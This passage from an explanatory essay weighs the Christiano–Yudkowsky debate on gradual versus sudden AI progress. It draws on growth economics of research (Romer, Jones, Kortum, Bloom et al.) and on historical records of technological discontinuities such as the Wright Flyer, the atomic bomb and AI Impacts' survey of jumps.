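It also assumes that investors and researchers can see where the value is. Yudkowsky doubted this. Markets were falling sharply that week over the troubles of the Chinese property developer Evergrande, which he had been reading about several weeks earlier. If heavily traded markets react so late, he saw no reason to expect research money to reach the right place early. Christiano replied that the overall market had fallen only a percent or two, and that his argument required only enough foresight for several groups to be working on a valuable problem before one of them solved it.

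A forum member who followed the debate questioned whether smooth progress is evidence against large ideas. A new idea usually needs a lot of work before it performs well, so the trend might become steeper without a visible jump, even if much of the later progress depended on the idea. Christiano found this broadly compatible with his view. He said that a new approach usually starts worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest heavily before it takes the lead. Another reader doubted that new ideas make the trend steeper, because Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has needed one new technique after another just to continue.

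Smooth trends are therefore good evidence that no team will suddenly get years ahead in a large industry. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the ideas behind them, because a steady trend may depend on a series of major ones.

### The Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI would be more like an innovation or like the performance of a whole industry, and Christiano accepted this description. An industry's performance, such as the price of solar panels, reflects thousands of improvements and tends to change gradually, whereas an innovation can come from a single workshop. Christiano argued that innovations seldom have large effects at that early stage, because they start small and become industries as they grow. He thought deep learning was already an industry, since a new idea in the field was increasingly worth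 about as much as a modest increase in model size.

Both Christiano and Yudkowsky could use the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Wright Flyer, as an example. Christiano pointed out that engineers had to improve aeroplanes greatly before they mattered, and that aviation became an industry along the way. Yudkowsky emphasised that the brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower. Nate Soares of MIRI summed up the difference. In Christiano's view, AI had its Wright Flyer in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, and researchers had been slowly turning it into something like commercial aviation ever since. In Yudkowsky's view, large insights were still missing, and the first machine built with them could simply start to fly.

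The Flyer's history supports Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly an ability can appear and Christiano's view of how slowly it becomes important. To use it as a model for a sudden AI takeoff, Yudkowsky has to add that AGI could do its own engineering, so it would not need decades of outside work.

The atomic bomb is harder for Christiano to explain, and he described it as close to the outer limit of what he found plausible. It required many advances in physics and engineering, but none of them produced a nuclear explosion until the first test, which released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Christiano stressed that the project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that paid for it accounted, by his estimate, for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought that with a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb would have been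 a significant but not incredible improvement in destruction per dollar.

Yudkowsky sarcastically suggested that Christiano could dismiss the atomic bomb by arguing that it did not change the outcome of the war, and that someone could surely graph destruction against the whole industry's spending in a way that made the bomb fit the existing trend. He was right that the choice of measure matters, since the power of a single bomb jumped far more than destruction per dollar did. But the bomb took such a large project to build that it is a poor example of a cheap secret.

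Christiano also expected that a slightly worse AI will transform the world before an incredibly intelligent one arrives. Yudkowsky thought this did not follow, because an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights might have far less than 95% of the effect. He noted that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and he gave chimpanzees and humans as another example.

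Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so the usefulness of AI should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that a sudden step like the one from ape to human must still be possible, whether or not anyone aims for it. Both points seem right, but we can learn little from human evolution about how often engineers trying to make useful products will come across such a step.

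### Can older technologies tell us about a new one?

Christiano relied on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Bensinger accepted that history is more like a well-designed game, in which players gain small advantages, than one in which someone keeps finding a cheat code that makes them emperor. But he doubted that this is strong evidence about AGI. He argued that even a hundred facts like "the first steam engine did not take over the world" would be little evidence about minds, because what people consider important has no bearing on how nature works. Likewise, a customer in a bookshop does not worry that most shops sell no books. He preferred to reason from humans, because in their case general intelligence has already taken over the world.

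Bensinger asked his readers to imagine someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day allow bombs that can destroy cities, and who wonders whether such a bomb could also set fire to the atmosphere. He thought that even rough physical reasoning would be a better guide than records of how quickly boats and buildings had grown. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that he expected AGI to behave like AGI and that he made little use of base rates in his own forecasts.

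Shah defended the base rate as a starting point. He argued that if new discoveries rarely have large immediate effects across many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He gave the example of a claim that Alice, a stranger, keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her house. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should put the probability below 10%, then raise it a little on learning that she loves Halloween, and a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every year. Shah knew of no fact about AI that would justify a similar increase. He saw no more reason to expect something special when AI reaches human level than when engineers first build a bridge longer than ten metres.

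Ngo thought that we could at least learn about researchers from history. If great leaps of insight are rare, and one route to AGI does not require one, then people are more likely to take that route. Bensinger replied that the route does not determine how powerful the result will be. That is true, and it matters for judging how dangerous AGI is. But the insight and production views disagree about how people make progress, and Ngo's use of history is reasonable for that question.

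Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's reasoning would apply equally to many startups. They too claim that they are about to transform an industry, and their claims depend on facts about the physical world that outsiders don't know. Karnofsky did not see how he could give AGI's sudden arrival more than a 5% chance on such grounds without doing the same for all these startups' claims. His example was Peter Thiel, from whom Bensinger had taken the idea of secrets. Thiel had been a very successful investor, yet Karnofsky thought none of the ambitious physical-technology companies Thiel had backed had come close to its original vision.

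Bensinger's argument shows that past technologies set no upper limit on what a new mechanism can do, but there still needs to be evidence that AGI involves such a mechanism, which is what Shah and Karnofsky were asking for. The remaining disagreement was partly about probabilities. Bensinger could understand someone who gave a 25% chance to the kind of world Yudkowsky describes and thought Yudkowsky's apparent 90% absurd, but he found 5% baffling. On whether general intelligence differs in kind from existing neural networks, the question Shah raised, developments since 2021 have so far favoured Shah's side, because the systems that now do a growing share of AI development are larger and further-trained successors of GPT-3.

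Yudkowsky also argued that gradualist reasoning fails for individuals. He had heard that Steve Jobs looked for a successor at Apple nearly as good as himself and could not find one at any price. Yudkowsky had written his long series of LessWrong essays partly to produce younger people with abilities like his, and judged that this had largely failed. He suspected that exceptional people have few near equals because so many things have to go right in their development, and he saw no reason why leading AI projects should have closer rivals.

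Christiano thought technologies could improve steadily even though people differ greatly in ability. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought ordinary statistics could explain Jobs's success. Very few people are near the top in several traits at once, and a large market multiplies the value of small differences in ability. Based on similar data about companies and inventions, Shulman expected the leaders in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead. He thought Hanson expected AI projects to be more evenly matched than companies in most markets are. Economic evidence can therefore support expecting the best team to have a real lead, though usually a short one.

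### Is research even the main source of growth?

In a broader form of the production view, research itself is a fairly small part of economic growth. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defended this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from AI that does ordinary jobs, rather than from research and development (R&D). The heads of several AI companies, by contrast, had written that AI's greatest benefits would come through science.

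They began with labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, which grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, which means that each worker had more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of additional labour and capital. Erdil and Barnett then estimated how much of that remainder was due to R&D:

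- For research that private firms pay for, they used a government estimate of 0.2 points a year, from the series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.
- For public research, they relied on *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who credited government-funded R&D with about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity since the Second World War. A quarter of 0.8 is another 0.2 points.

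The total of 0.4 points is about 20% of 1.9, and Erdil and Barnett attributed much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. They estimated that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. They concluded that an AI able to do any job would add more by working across the whole economy than by doing only research.

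They anticipated the objection that these data undercount the benefits of one firm's research to others. They replied that even if R&D caused all the growth in total factor productivity, 1% more R&D would raise output by only about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour would.

The 0.2 points for private research have a different problem, because they consist entirely of spillovers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the example of a drug company that develops a new treatment. If a competitor studies the treatment and makes a better one, the competitor's gain is a spillover. The first company's own earnings are a direct return, which the Bureau leaves out of the 0.2 points because its measures of capital and labour already include it. The note cites a separate estimate that counting R&D as an investment would add 0.2 points a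 year to economic growth. A newer series, the Bureau's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, gives an average direct contribution of just under 0.3 points for 2020 to 2024, with large swings from year to year.

In December 2025, by contrast, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered the estimate for public research from a quarter to a fifth, or about 0.16 points. Adding 0.2 points for direct returns brings the total to roughly 0.56, or about 30% of labour productivity growth. This correction is rough because the figures cover different years and do not measure quite the same thing.

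The spillover figure also depends on an assumed rate of return. The Bureau multiplies this rate by the yearly increase in the stock of R&D and divides by the previous year's output:

contribution to growth = (rate of return × increase in R&D stock) ÷ previous year's output

Its 2012 note used a rate of 30% for private research, meaning that each extra dollar of R&D would add 30 cents a year to output elsewhere. A rate of 60% would raise the contribution from 0.2 points to 0.4.

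Even with better estimates of spillovers, the method would have a deeper problem. When firms buy better machines that came from research, growth accounting credits the purchase to investment, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges. A company that replaces its typewriters with computers adds to its capital, but without earlier research there would have been no computers to buy. Some of the half that Erdil and Barnett assign to capital therefore depends on research too. Their figure is evidence that growth needs much more than formal research, but it is weaker evidence that growth would have continued at 80% of its speed without that research.

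It is also not evidence that the value of research is spread evenly among ideas. The Bureau's note gives some reason to think it isn't. Large parts of public research seem to have almost no effect on productivity, so if public research as a whole has high returns, a few projects must have had extremely high returns. The note mentions military support for early computers and the government's role in creating the internet.

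Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They reviewed 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in a US survey of occupations and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the six was among the five most important tasks, which included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs.

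This is persuasive for laboratory science, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Critics of the essay added that AI researchers are expensive to employ, their work faces little regulation, and one excellent result can make up for many failed attempts. AI companies also know this job better than any other they might try to automate. Erdil and Barnett argued separately that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, so a shortage of compute would probably soon limit what automated researchers could achieve. How soon depends on how far better thinking can replace additional experiments, and they knew of no good estimate of that.

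## How do economists model research, and can a few ideas still dominate?

Growth accounting estimates how much research has added to output. Economists model the rate of new progress with an idea production function, an equation that relates it to research inputs and existing knowledge. This function treats knowledge as one quantity that grows with effort, which fits the production view. Other models treat each idea as a random draw, and in some of these a few ideas account for most of the value.

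### The idea production function

Most economic models of research descend from Paul Romer's 1990 article *Endogenous Technological Change*. Romer started from the fact that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. A better way to make steel, for example, can help a thousand factories as easily as one. He concluded that the stock of human capital, roughly the number of skilled people, determines the rate of growth. In a simplified version, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate.

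History did not fit this prediction, as the economist Charles Jones pointed out. Research employment in the industrialised countries had risen dramatically, but productivity growth had not increased. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, therefore modified Romer's model. In the notation used here, his equation is:

g = θ L^λ A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, and g is its growth rate. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about three times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1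 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves each time knowledge doubles. Romer's case is β = 0 and λ = 1, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these quantities.

Old ideas can still help researchers find new ones when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, researchers who know more make larger advances in absolute terms, but the advances grow more slowly than knowledge itself. The absolute advances shrink as knowledge grows only if β is above 1.

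Suppose now that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. The term L^λ then grows at the rate λn, which speeds progress up, while A^(−β) falls at the rate βg, which slows it down. Growth is steady when the two cancel, so λn = βg, and therefore:

g = λn/β

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so steady growth equals r times n. r is also the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forecasters apply r to AI systems that do AI research. ParrotRobot, a LessWrong member, describes models of this kind as a tug of war between diminishing returns and growing research capacity.

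For example, if the number of researchers grows by 6% a year, λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, then r is one third and productivity grows by 2% a year. Productivity doubles in about 35 years, by which time there are eight times as many researchers. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by √8, or about 2.8, and the extra knowledge divides it by 2^1.5, which is the same amount. The eightfold increase in researchers therefore only keeps growth at 2%. In Romer's case, the same increase would have raised growth from 2% to 16%.

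If the number of researchers stopped increasing, growth in this example would fall slowly, to 1% after 33 years and 0.5% after a century. If the number instead doubled overnight and then kept growing by 6% a year, growth would jump to 2.8% and gradually return to 2%. Knowledge would end up about 26% above its old path and stay there.

The values of λ and β are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that pooled many estimates. One found weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at a given time. The second result gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about headcount, although λ would have to be close to zero for extra researchers to be nearly useless.

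### How much harder have ideas become?

The best-known attempt to measure the change treats growth as a product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this formula to the whole US economy and to particular products, industries and firms. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, then divided the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

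Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year, doubling about every two years. The number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. They also found declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine. They estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its overall growth rate.

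The returns to research in chips were high despite the 18-fold rise in researchers. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. For the whole economy, doubling research every 13 years means raising it by 5.3% a year, so if productivity grows by between 1% and 2% a year, r is only about 0.2 to 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but extra research brought far more improvement in chips, at least if the researchers Bloom and colleagues counted were responsible for all of that improvement.

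All these results depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. They call this definition convenient and admit that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues consider a different definition in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage. The yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, so by this definition each researcher had become about 64,000 times more productive.

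Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between cases. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. Crop yields also rose by steady amounts, but Bloom and colleagues kept the percentage definition for them. Guzey and colleagues argue that if researchers choose the definition that makes past output look constant, measured productivity must fall whenever a field hires more people, whatever the pace of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, also questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

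Percentage growth is still a sensible way to measure the pace of technology, because a chip maker that added the same number of transistors every year would soon seem to be making almost no progress. The 18-fold figure is therefore good evidence that exponential progress in chips has needed more and more people, but not that great ideas have become rarer. The supply of great ideas could equally have stayed constant while each one took longer to develop.

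It is also hard to decide which researchers to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not put together a series for all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Erdil and colleagues say that for a chess program, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and that in a young field the narrower count often grows much faster. A count of researchers also omits other inputs, such as the compute for experiments. It may turn out that no available input measure explains the record significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect (λ = 0). That would more likely be because the data are weak than because research has no effect.

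Progress within one field can also slow while new fields keep opening. A study of vacuum tubes alone would have missed the transistor, which replaced them. To account for this possibility, Bloom and colleagues looked at total factor productivity for the whole economy, but that figure depends on how economists measure education, capital and output.

A smooth growth equation can also hide individual ideas, because the same average rate of progress can come from one large jump or a hundred small steps. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024, and measured how much less computation newer versions needed to play equally well. Most of the gains were small, but there was a clear jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore recommend modelling progress as a random process that allows both sudden jumps and gradual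 drift.

### Progress as the best of many draws

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) models research as repeated sampling of ideas that can differ enormously in quality. He wanted to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers occasionally have ideas for improving a product, and the quality of each idea is a random draw from a distribution. In the simplest version, this distribution never changes. An idea matters only if it is better than every earlier idea for that product, in which case the inventor patents it.

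This makes success rarer as research accumulates. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, explains why using weather records. In a stable climate, the chance that today is the hottest day so far is about one in 1,000 after 1,000 days of records, and about one in 10,000 after 10,000 days. Likewise, a field with ten times as many past draws needs ten times as many new ones to produce the same number of successes. If past and new draws grow at the same percentage rate, the number of patents per year stays constant.

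Productivity will then grow at a steady rate only if each patented idea is, on average, a fixed percentage better than the one it replaces. Kortum proved that this requires the distribution of ideas to have a Pareto tail, which is a standard example of a heavy tail. The chance that an idea is better than x is then:

P(quality > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

A smaller tail index α means a heavier tail, so extreme values are more common. Among N draws, we should expect N × x^(−α) to exceed x. The best draw is roughly the value of x at which N × x^(−α) = 1, so it grows as N^(1/α).

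The share of value that the top ideas hold follows from the same formula. The best fraction p of all ideas lies above a threshold of p^(−1/α). When α is greater than 1, the average value above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold. The average over all ideas is also α/(α − 1), because the lowest possible value is 1. The top fraction's share of the total is therefore p times its threshold, and the other terms cancel:

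share of the top fraction p = p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1−1/α)

The table compares two Pareto tails with a thin one, the exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as e^(−x).

| Distribution of ideas | Share of value held by the top 1% | How the best of N draws grows | Gain in the best idea from 1,000 to 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | about 46% | N^0.83 | about 6.8 times |
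| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | N^0.5 | about 3.2 times |
| Exponential (thin tail) | about 6% | ln N | about 1.3 times |

With an α of 1.2, the best idea in every 10,000 would account for about 22% of all value, and the worse half of ideas for only 11%. This is close to what the insight view describes. With a thin tail, the best ideas are only moderately better than ordinary good ones, and searching ten times as much improves the best find by about a third.

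Measuring each idea's share of the total value makes sense when people use many ideas side by side, for instance in different industries. When each new technique replaces the last, as in Kortum's model, only the best technique drawn matters.

### Why concentrated value rewards more searching

Kortum's model is also a special case of the idea production function. Let A be the best of N draws, so that A = N^(1/α), and let each researcher make one draw a year. N then increases by L each year, and the growth rate of A is:

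g = (1/α) × L/N = (1/α) × L × A^(−α)

Here λ is 1, β equals α, and r is 1/α. A heavy tail with an α of 1.2 gives an r of about 0.83, while an α of 2 gives 0.5. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year, productivity would grow by 3.3% a year with an α of 1.2 and by 2% with an α of 2.

In this model, the more a few ideas dominate, the more adding researchers helps. The next draw is equally likely to set a record under every distribution, but with a heavier tail, a new record is likely to beat the old one by more. Someone who accepts the insight view's claim about concentration therefore has a reason to want a larger research effort, which people who hold the production view usually recommend.

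A small group of researchers could sustain exponential progress only if the distribution of idea quality had an extraordinarily heavy tail. Jones shows that a constant number of researchers, each drawing ideas at a constant rate, would produce steady exponential growth only if the logarithm of an idea's quality followed a Pareto distribution. That would imply far larger differences between firms than we observe, and Jones presents the case to illustrate his method, not as a realistic account of growth.

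Sampling from a fixed pool also doesn't fit every technology. The r of about 5 for computer chips would require an α of about 0.2, and the average value of an idea would then be infinite. More likely, chip engineers used each improvement to find the next. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of Kortum's paper, leaves out this kind of spillover for simplicity. When Kortum set the model to match separate estimates of how strongly productivity responds to research, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth. This suggests, as Erdil and Barnett's accounting did, that much of growth comes from other sources.

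### Can many small ideas produce the same growth?

Jones doubted that growth needs a heavy tail. He noted that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for instance, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of m ingredients, there are 2^m possible recipes. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, and 20 allow about a million.

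Most combinations are worthless. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations were like chicken ice cream. But there are so many that some can be very good even if quality has a thin-tailed distribution. If that distribution is exponential, the quality of the best combination rises with the logarithm of the number tried. Since m ingredients allow 2^m combinations, and the logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m, going from 10 ingredients to 20 roughly doubles the quality of the best combination. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too.

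In Jones's version, each successful idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth needs an ever larger number of successes, while in Kortum's version successes are large and a constant number is enough. Patent records allow a rough test. Kortum pointed out that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculated that if Kortum's model were right, this rise in patents would have made economic growth eight times as fast.

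Changes in patent law could explain some of the increase, so Jones also looked at breakthrough patents, which researchers had identified by finding patents whose text differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones. Their number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then increased about eightfold by 2002. Patenting also increased between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes. Jones concluded that the evidence fits a thin tail and many small ideas better, while admitting that none of the measures is perfect.

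This supports the production view, because growth did not speed up as breakthrough patents multiplied, so the average one probably added less. But a count gives a transistor and a better bottle cap the same weight, so it can't show how much of the value comes from the top 1%. The thin-tailed model also has a problem, because it implies that percentage differences in productivity between firms shrink towards zero in the long run, as do the profit margins that reward inventors. Jones acknowledges that economists would need another explanation for both.

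Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) describes a new model by Zhang Chen in which the search for ideas drives both economic growth and the sizes of firms. In the model, the largest firms pull further ahead of the rest over time, and firm sizes approach Zipf's distribution, in which the largest firm is about twice the size of the second largest and three times the size of the third. However, a firm can become large through many small ideas as well as through large ones.

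### Who finds the rare ideas, and when?

In the heavy-tailed model, a few ideas can account for most of the value, while the number of researchers determines how soon someone finds them. Suppose one idea in a million is good enough to transform a field. If 1,000 researchers each have ten ideas a year, they will take 100 years on average to find one, and 10,000 researchers will take ten. The discovery is equally valuable in both cases, and whoever makes it becomes equally famous.

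By the same arithmetic, if that person had never lived, researchers in the large field would have needed another ten years on average to find something as good, and those in the small field another century. Discoveries in small fields should therefore depend more on particular people, even when all researchers are equally able.

In Kortum's model, all researchers draw ideas equally often from the same distribution. But researchers differ in ability, and if one has as many good ideas as a hundred colleagues, counting people is misleading. Dividing research spending by wages only partly corrects for this. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that as a field expands, the researchers who join may be less productive than those already in it. If so, the effort behind Moore's law has risen less than 18-fold, and that figure overstates how much harder ideas have become to find.

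Exceptional ability can also be a reason to search more widely for researchers. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were underdeveloped and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. He calls the prospect of reaching them "finding new Einsteins". If ability has a heavy-tailed distribution, the best researchers in a larger pool of candidates should be better than the best in a smaller one.

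These models also largely leave out research taste. In Kortum's model, researchers can't even choose which product to work on, which he called a strong assumption. Jones answers a related worry, that nobody could evaluate so many combinations, by pointing to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without considering most of the possible lines. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. If taste only lets a researcher learn more from each experiment, more labour can substitute for it. But some people may see promising ideas that nobody else would consider. They would be drawing ideas from a different distribution, and no number of ordinary colleagues could replace them. Yudkowsky's claims about exceptional researchers require something like this second kind of taste.

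The models also handle the order of discoveries poorly. Jones notes that the smartphone had to come after the telephone, radio and semiconductors, and he allows for this by letting each new idea become an ingredient in later ones. But he treats the quality of every recipe as an independent draw, even when two recipes share nearly all their ingredients. In practice, a good result often leads researchers to try similar things, and a failure can rule out a whole approach. The models set no minimum time for each step in a sequence of discoveries either, so they may understate serial causal depth, Yudkowsky's term for the limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress.

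## Were breakthroughs and their discoverers indispensable in past technology and science?

Growth models are compatible with either view, so the evidence has to come from the history of particular technologies and sciences. Economists have measured how much of the improvement came from major innovations. It is harder to find out how much later those innovations would have come without the people who made them.

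### Small improvements and valuable inventions

Some of the best evidence for the production view comes from economists who studied a single industry's costs. John Enos's *A Measure of the Rate of Technological Progress in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1958) examined four major processes that refineries had adopted, including two ways of "cracking" heavy oil into lighter fuels. Enos separated the savings from introducing each process from the savings due to engineers' later improvements to it. New processes reduced costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and later improvements by 4.5% a year. Over ten years, those rates would cut costs by 14% and 37%.

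Samuel Hollander (1965) found something similar in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, his study of DuPont's rayon plants. He traced falls in unit costs to particular technical changes and classed each as major or minor by how difficult it had been to develop. In most of the plants, the minor changes together saved more than the major ones.

But these improvements depended on earlier inventions. Nobody could have spent ten years refining catalytic cracking if it had not been invented, and the easy improvements to older processes would probably have run out. Enos and Hollander therefore show how much of the saving came from later work, but not how much of that saving would have occurred without the original inventions.

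Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, studied US private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They could not observe innovations directly, so they inferred them from the jobs that businesses created and destroyed. When a firm takes over a rival's market with a better product, it gains many jobs and the rival loses many. When a firm improves its own product, fewer jobs usually move. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, which contributed more by improving their own products than by taking over other firms' products. This fits the production view only loosely, because a chip maker may need a major idea to improve its own chips.

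Other economists have compared the value of individual inventions and found it extremely concentrated. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, collected eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. For one set, researchers had asked the owners of German patents for the lowest price they would have accepted for each patent had they known how profitable it would become. In each set, the most valuable 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. If the values followed a Pareto distribution, these shares would imply a tail index between just above 1 and about 1.5, which is a very heavy tail.

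The breakthrough patents that Jones counted come from *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), which scored US patents since 1840 by comparing their texts with those of earlier and later patents. The paper defined breakthroughs as the patents scoring in the top tenth. Industries with more breakthroughs tended to have faster productivity growth afterwards, which suggests that the scores capture something important. But because breakthroughs are defined as a fixed share of patents, counting them doesn't measure how much of the total value they produced.

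Both sets of findings can be right, because the economists divided up progress differently. Suppose a company patents 100 inventions. One becomes a process that saves $90 million, of which $65 million comes from improvements that engineers make over the next 20 years. The other 99 save $10 million between them. Scherer and Harhoff would find that 1% of the inventions produced 90% of the value, while Enos would find that most of the savings came from small improvements. The $65 million depended on both the original invention and the later work on it.

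### How often did technology jump?

Costs and patent values are poor measures of how suddenly progress came. A sudden jump would be some evidence that one innovation did what years of ordinary work had not. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early the advance came. Suppose a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that now raises it to 800 brings 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early.

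The group counted any jump of more than ten years' progress and called those of at least 100 years large. It found 88 jumps in 20 of the trends, of which 39 were large. Many occurred in records so sparse or irregular that a departure from the trend was unremarkable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged that only 14 of the large jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend. These 14 resulted from ten events and occurred in 12 trends, or 32% of those studied.

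| Event | What jumped | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 62.5 metres, when the record had been about 13 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Hours instead of more than a week |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Far faster again than the first cable |
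| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Shells rose about 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times as fast as the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Nearly twice the previous record |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 4,500 times that of TNT, when the best had been about twice |
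| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | Over 90 kelvin, when the record had been about 30 |

On average, large and clear jumps made up 1.4% of the data points in a trend but 14% of its progress. Progress was therefore somewhat concentrated, though most of it came in other ways. In trends with at least one such jump, the jumps accounted for 38% of progress.

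Only some of the ten events depended on a decisive idea. The superconductor surprised physicists, whose theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and the bomb relied on newly discovered physics. By contrast, Grace suspects that the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* apparently because he thought an enormous ship would be a good idea. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The size of its jump depends on which earlier trend is used for comparison. The ship came about 400 years early compared with steady exponential growth in warship size, but the growth rate of warships had been rising, and compared with that trend it was only 11 to 13 years early.

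The Atlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump. According to Grace, the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, so if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Engineers spent the next 16 years improving both the speed and the range of aeroplanes. By the time one could fly far enough to cross, it was already much faster than any liner. Someone who had followed the range of aeroplanes would have expected the jump.

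Some famous inventions, including penicillin as a treatment for syphilis, produced no clear jump in progress. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. The previous drug was nearly as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the records are poor, and two obscure earlier gins look like larger advances.

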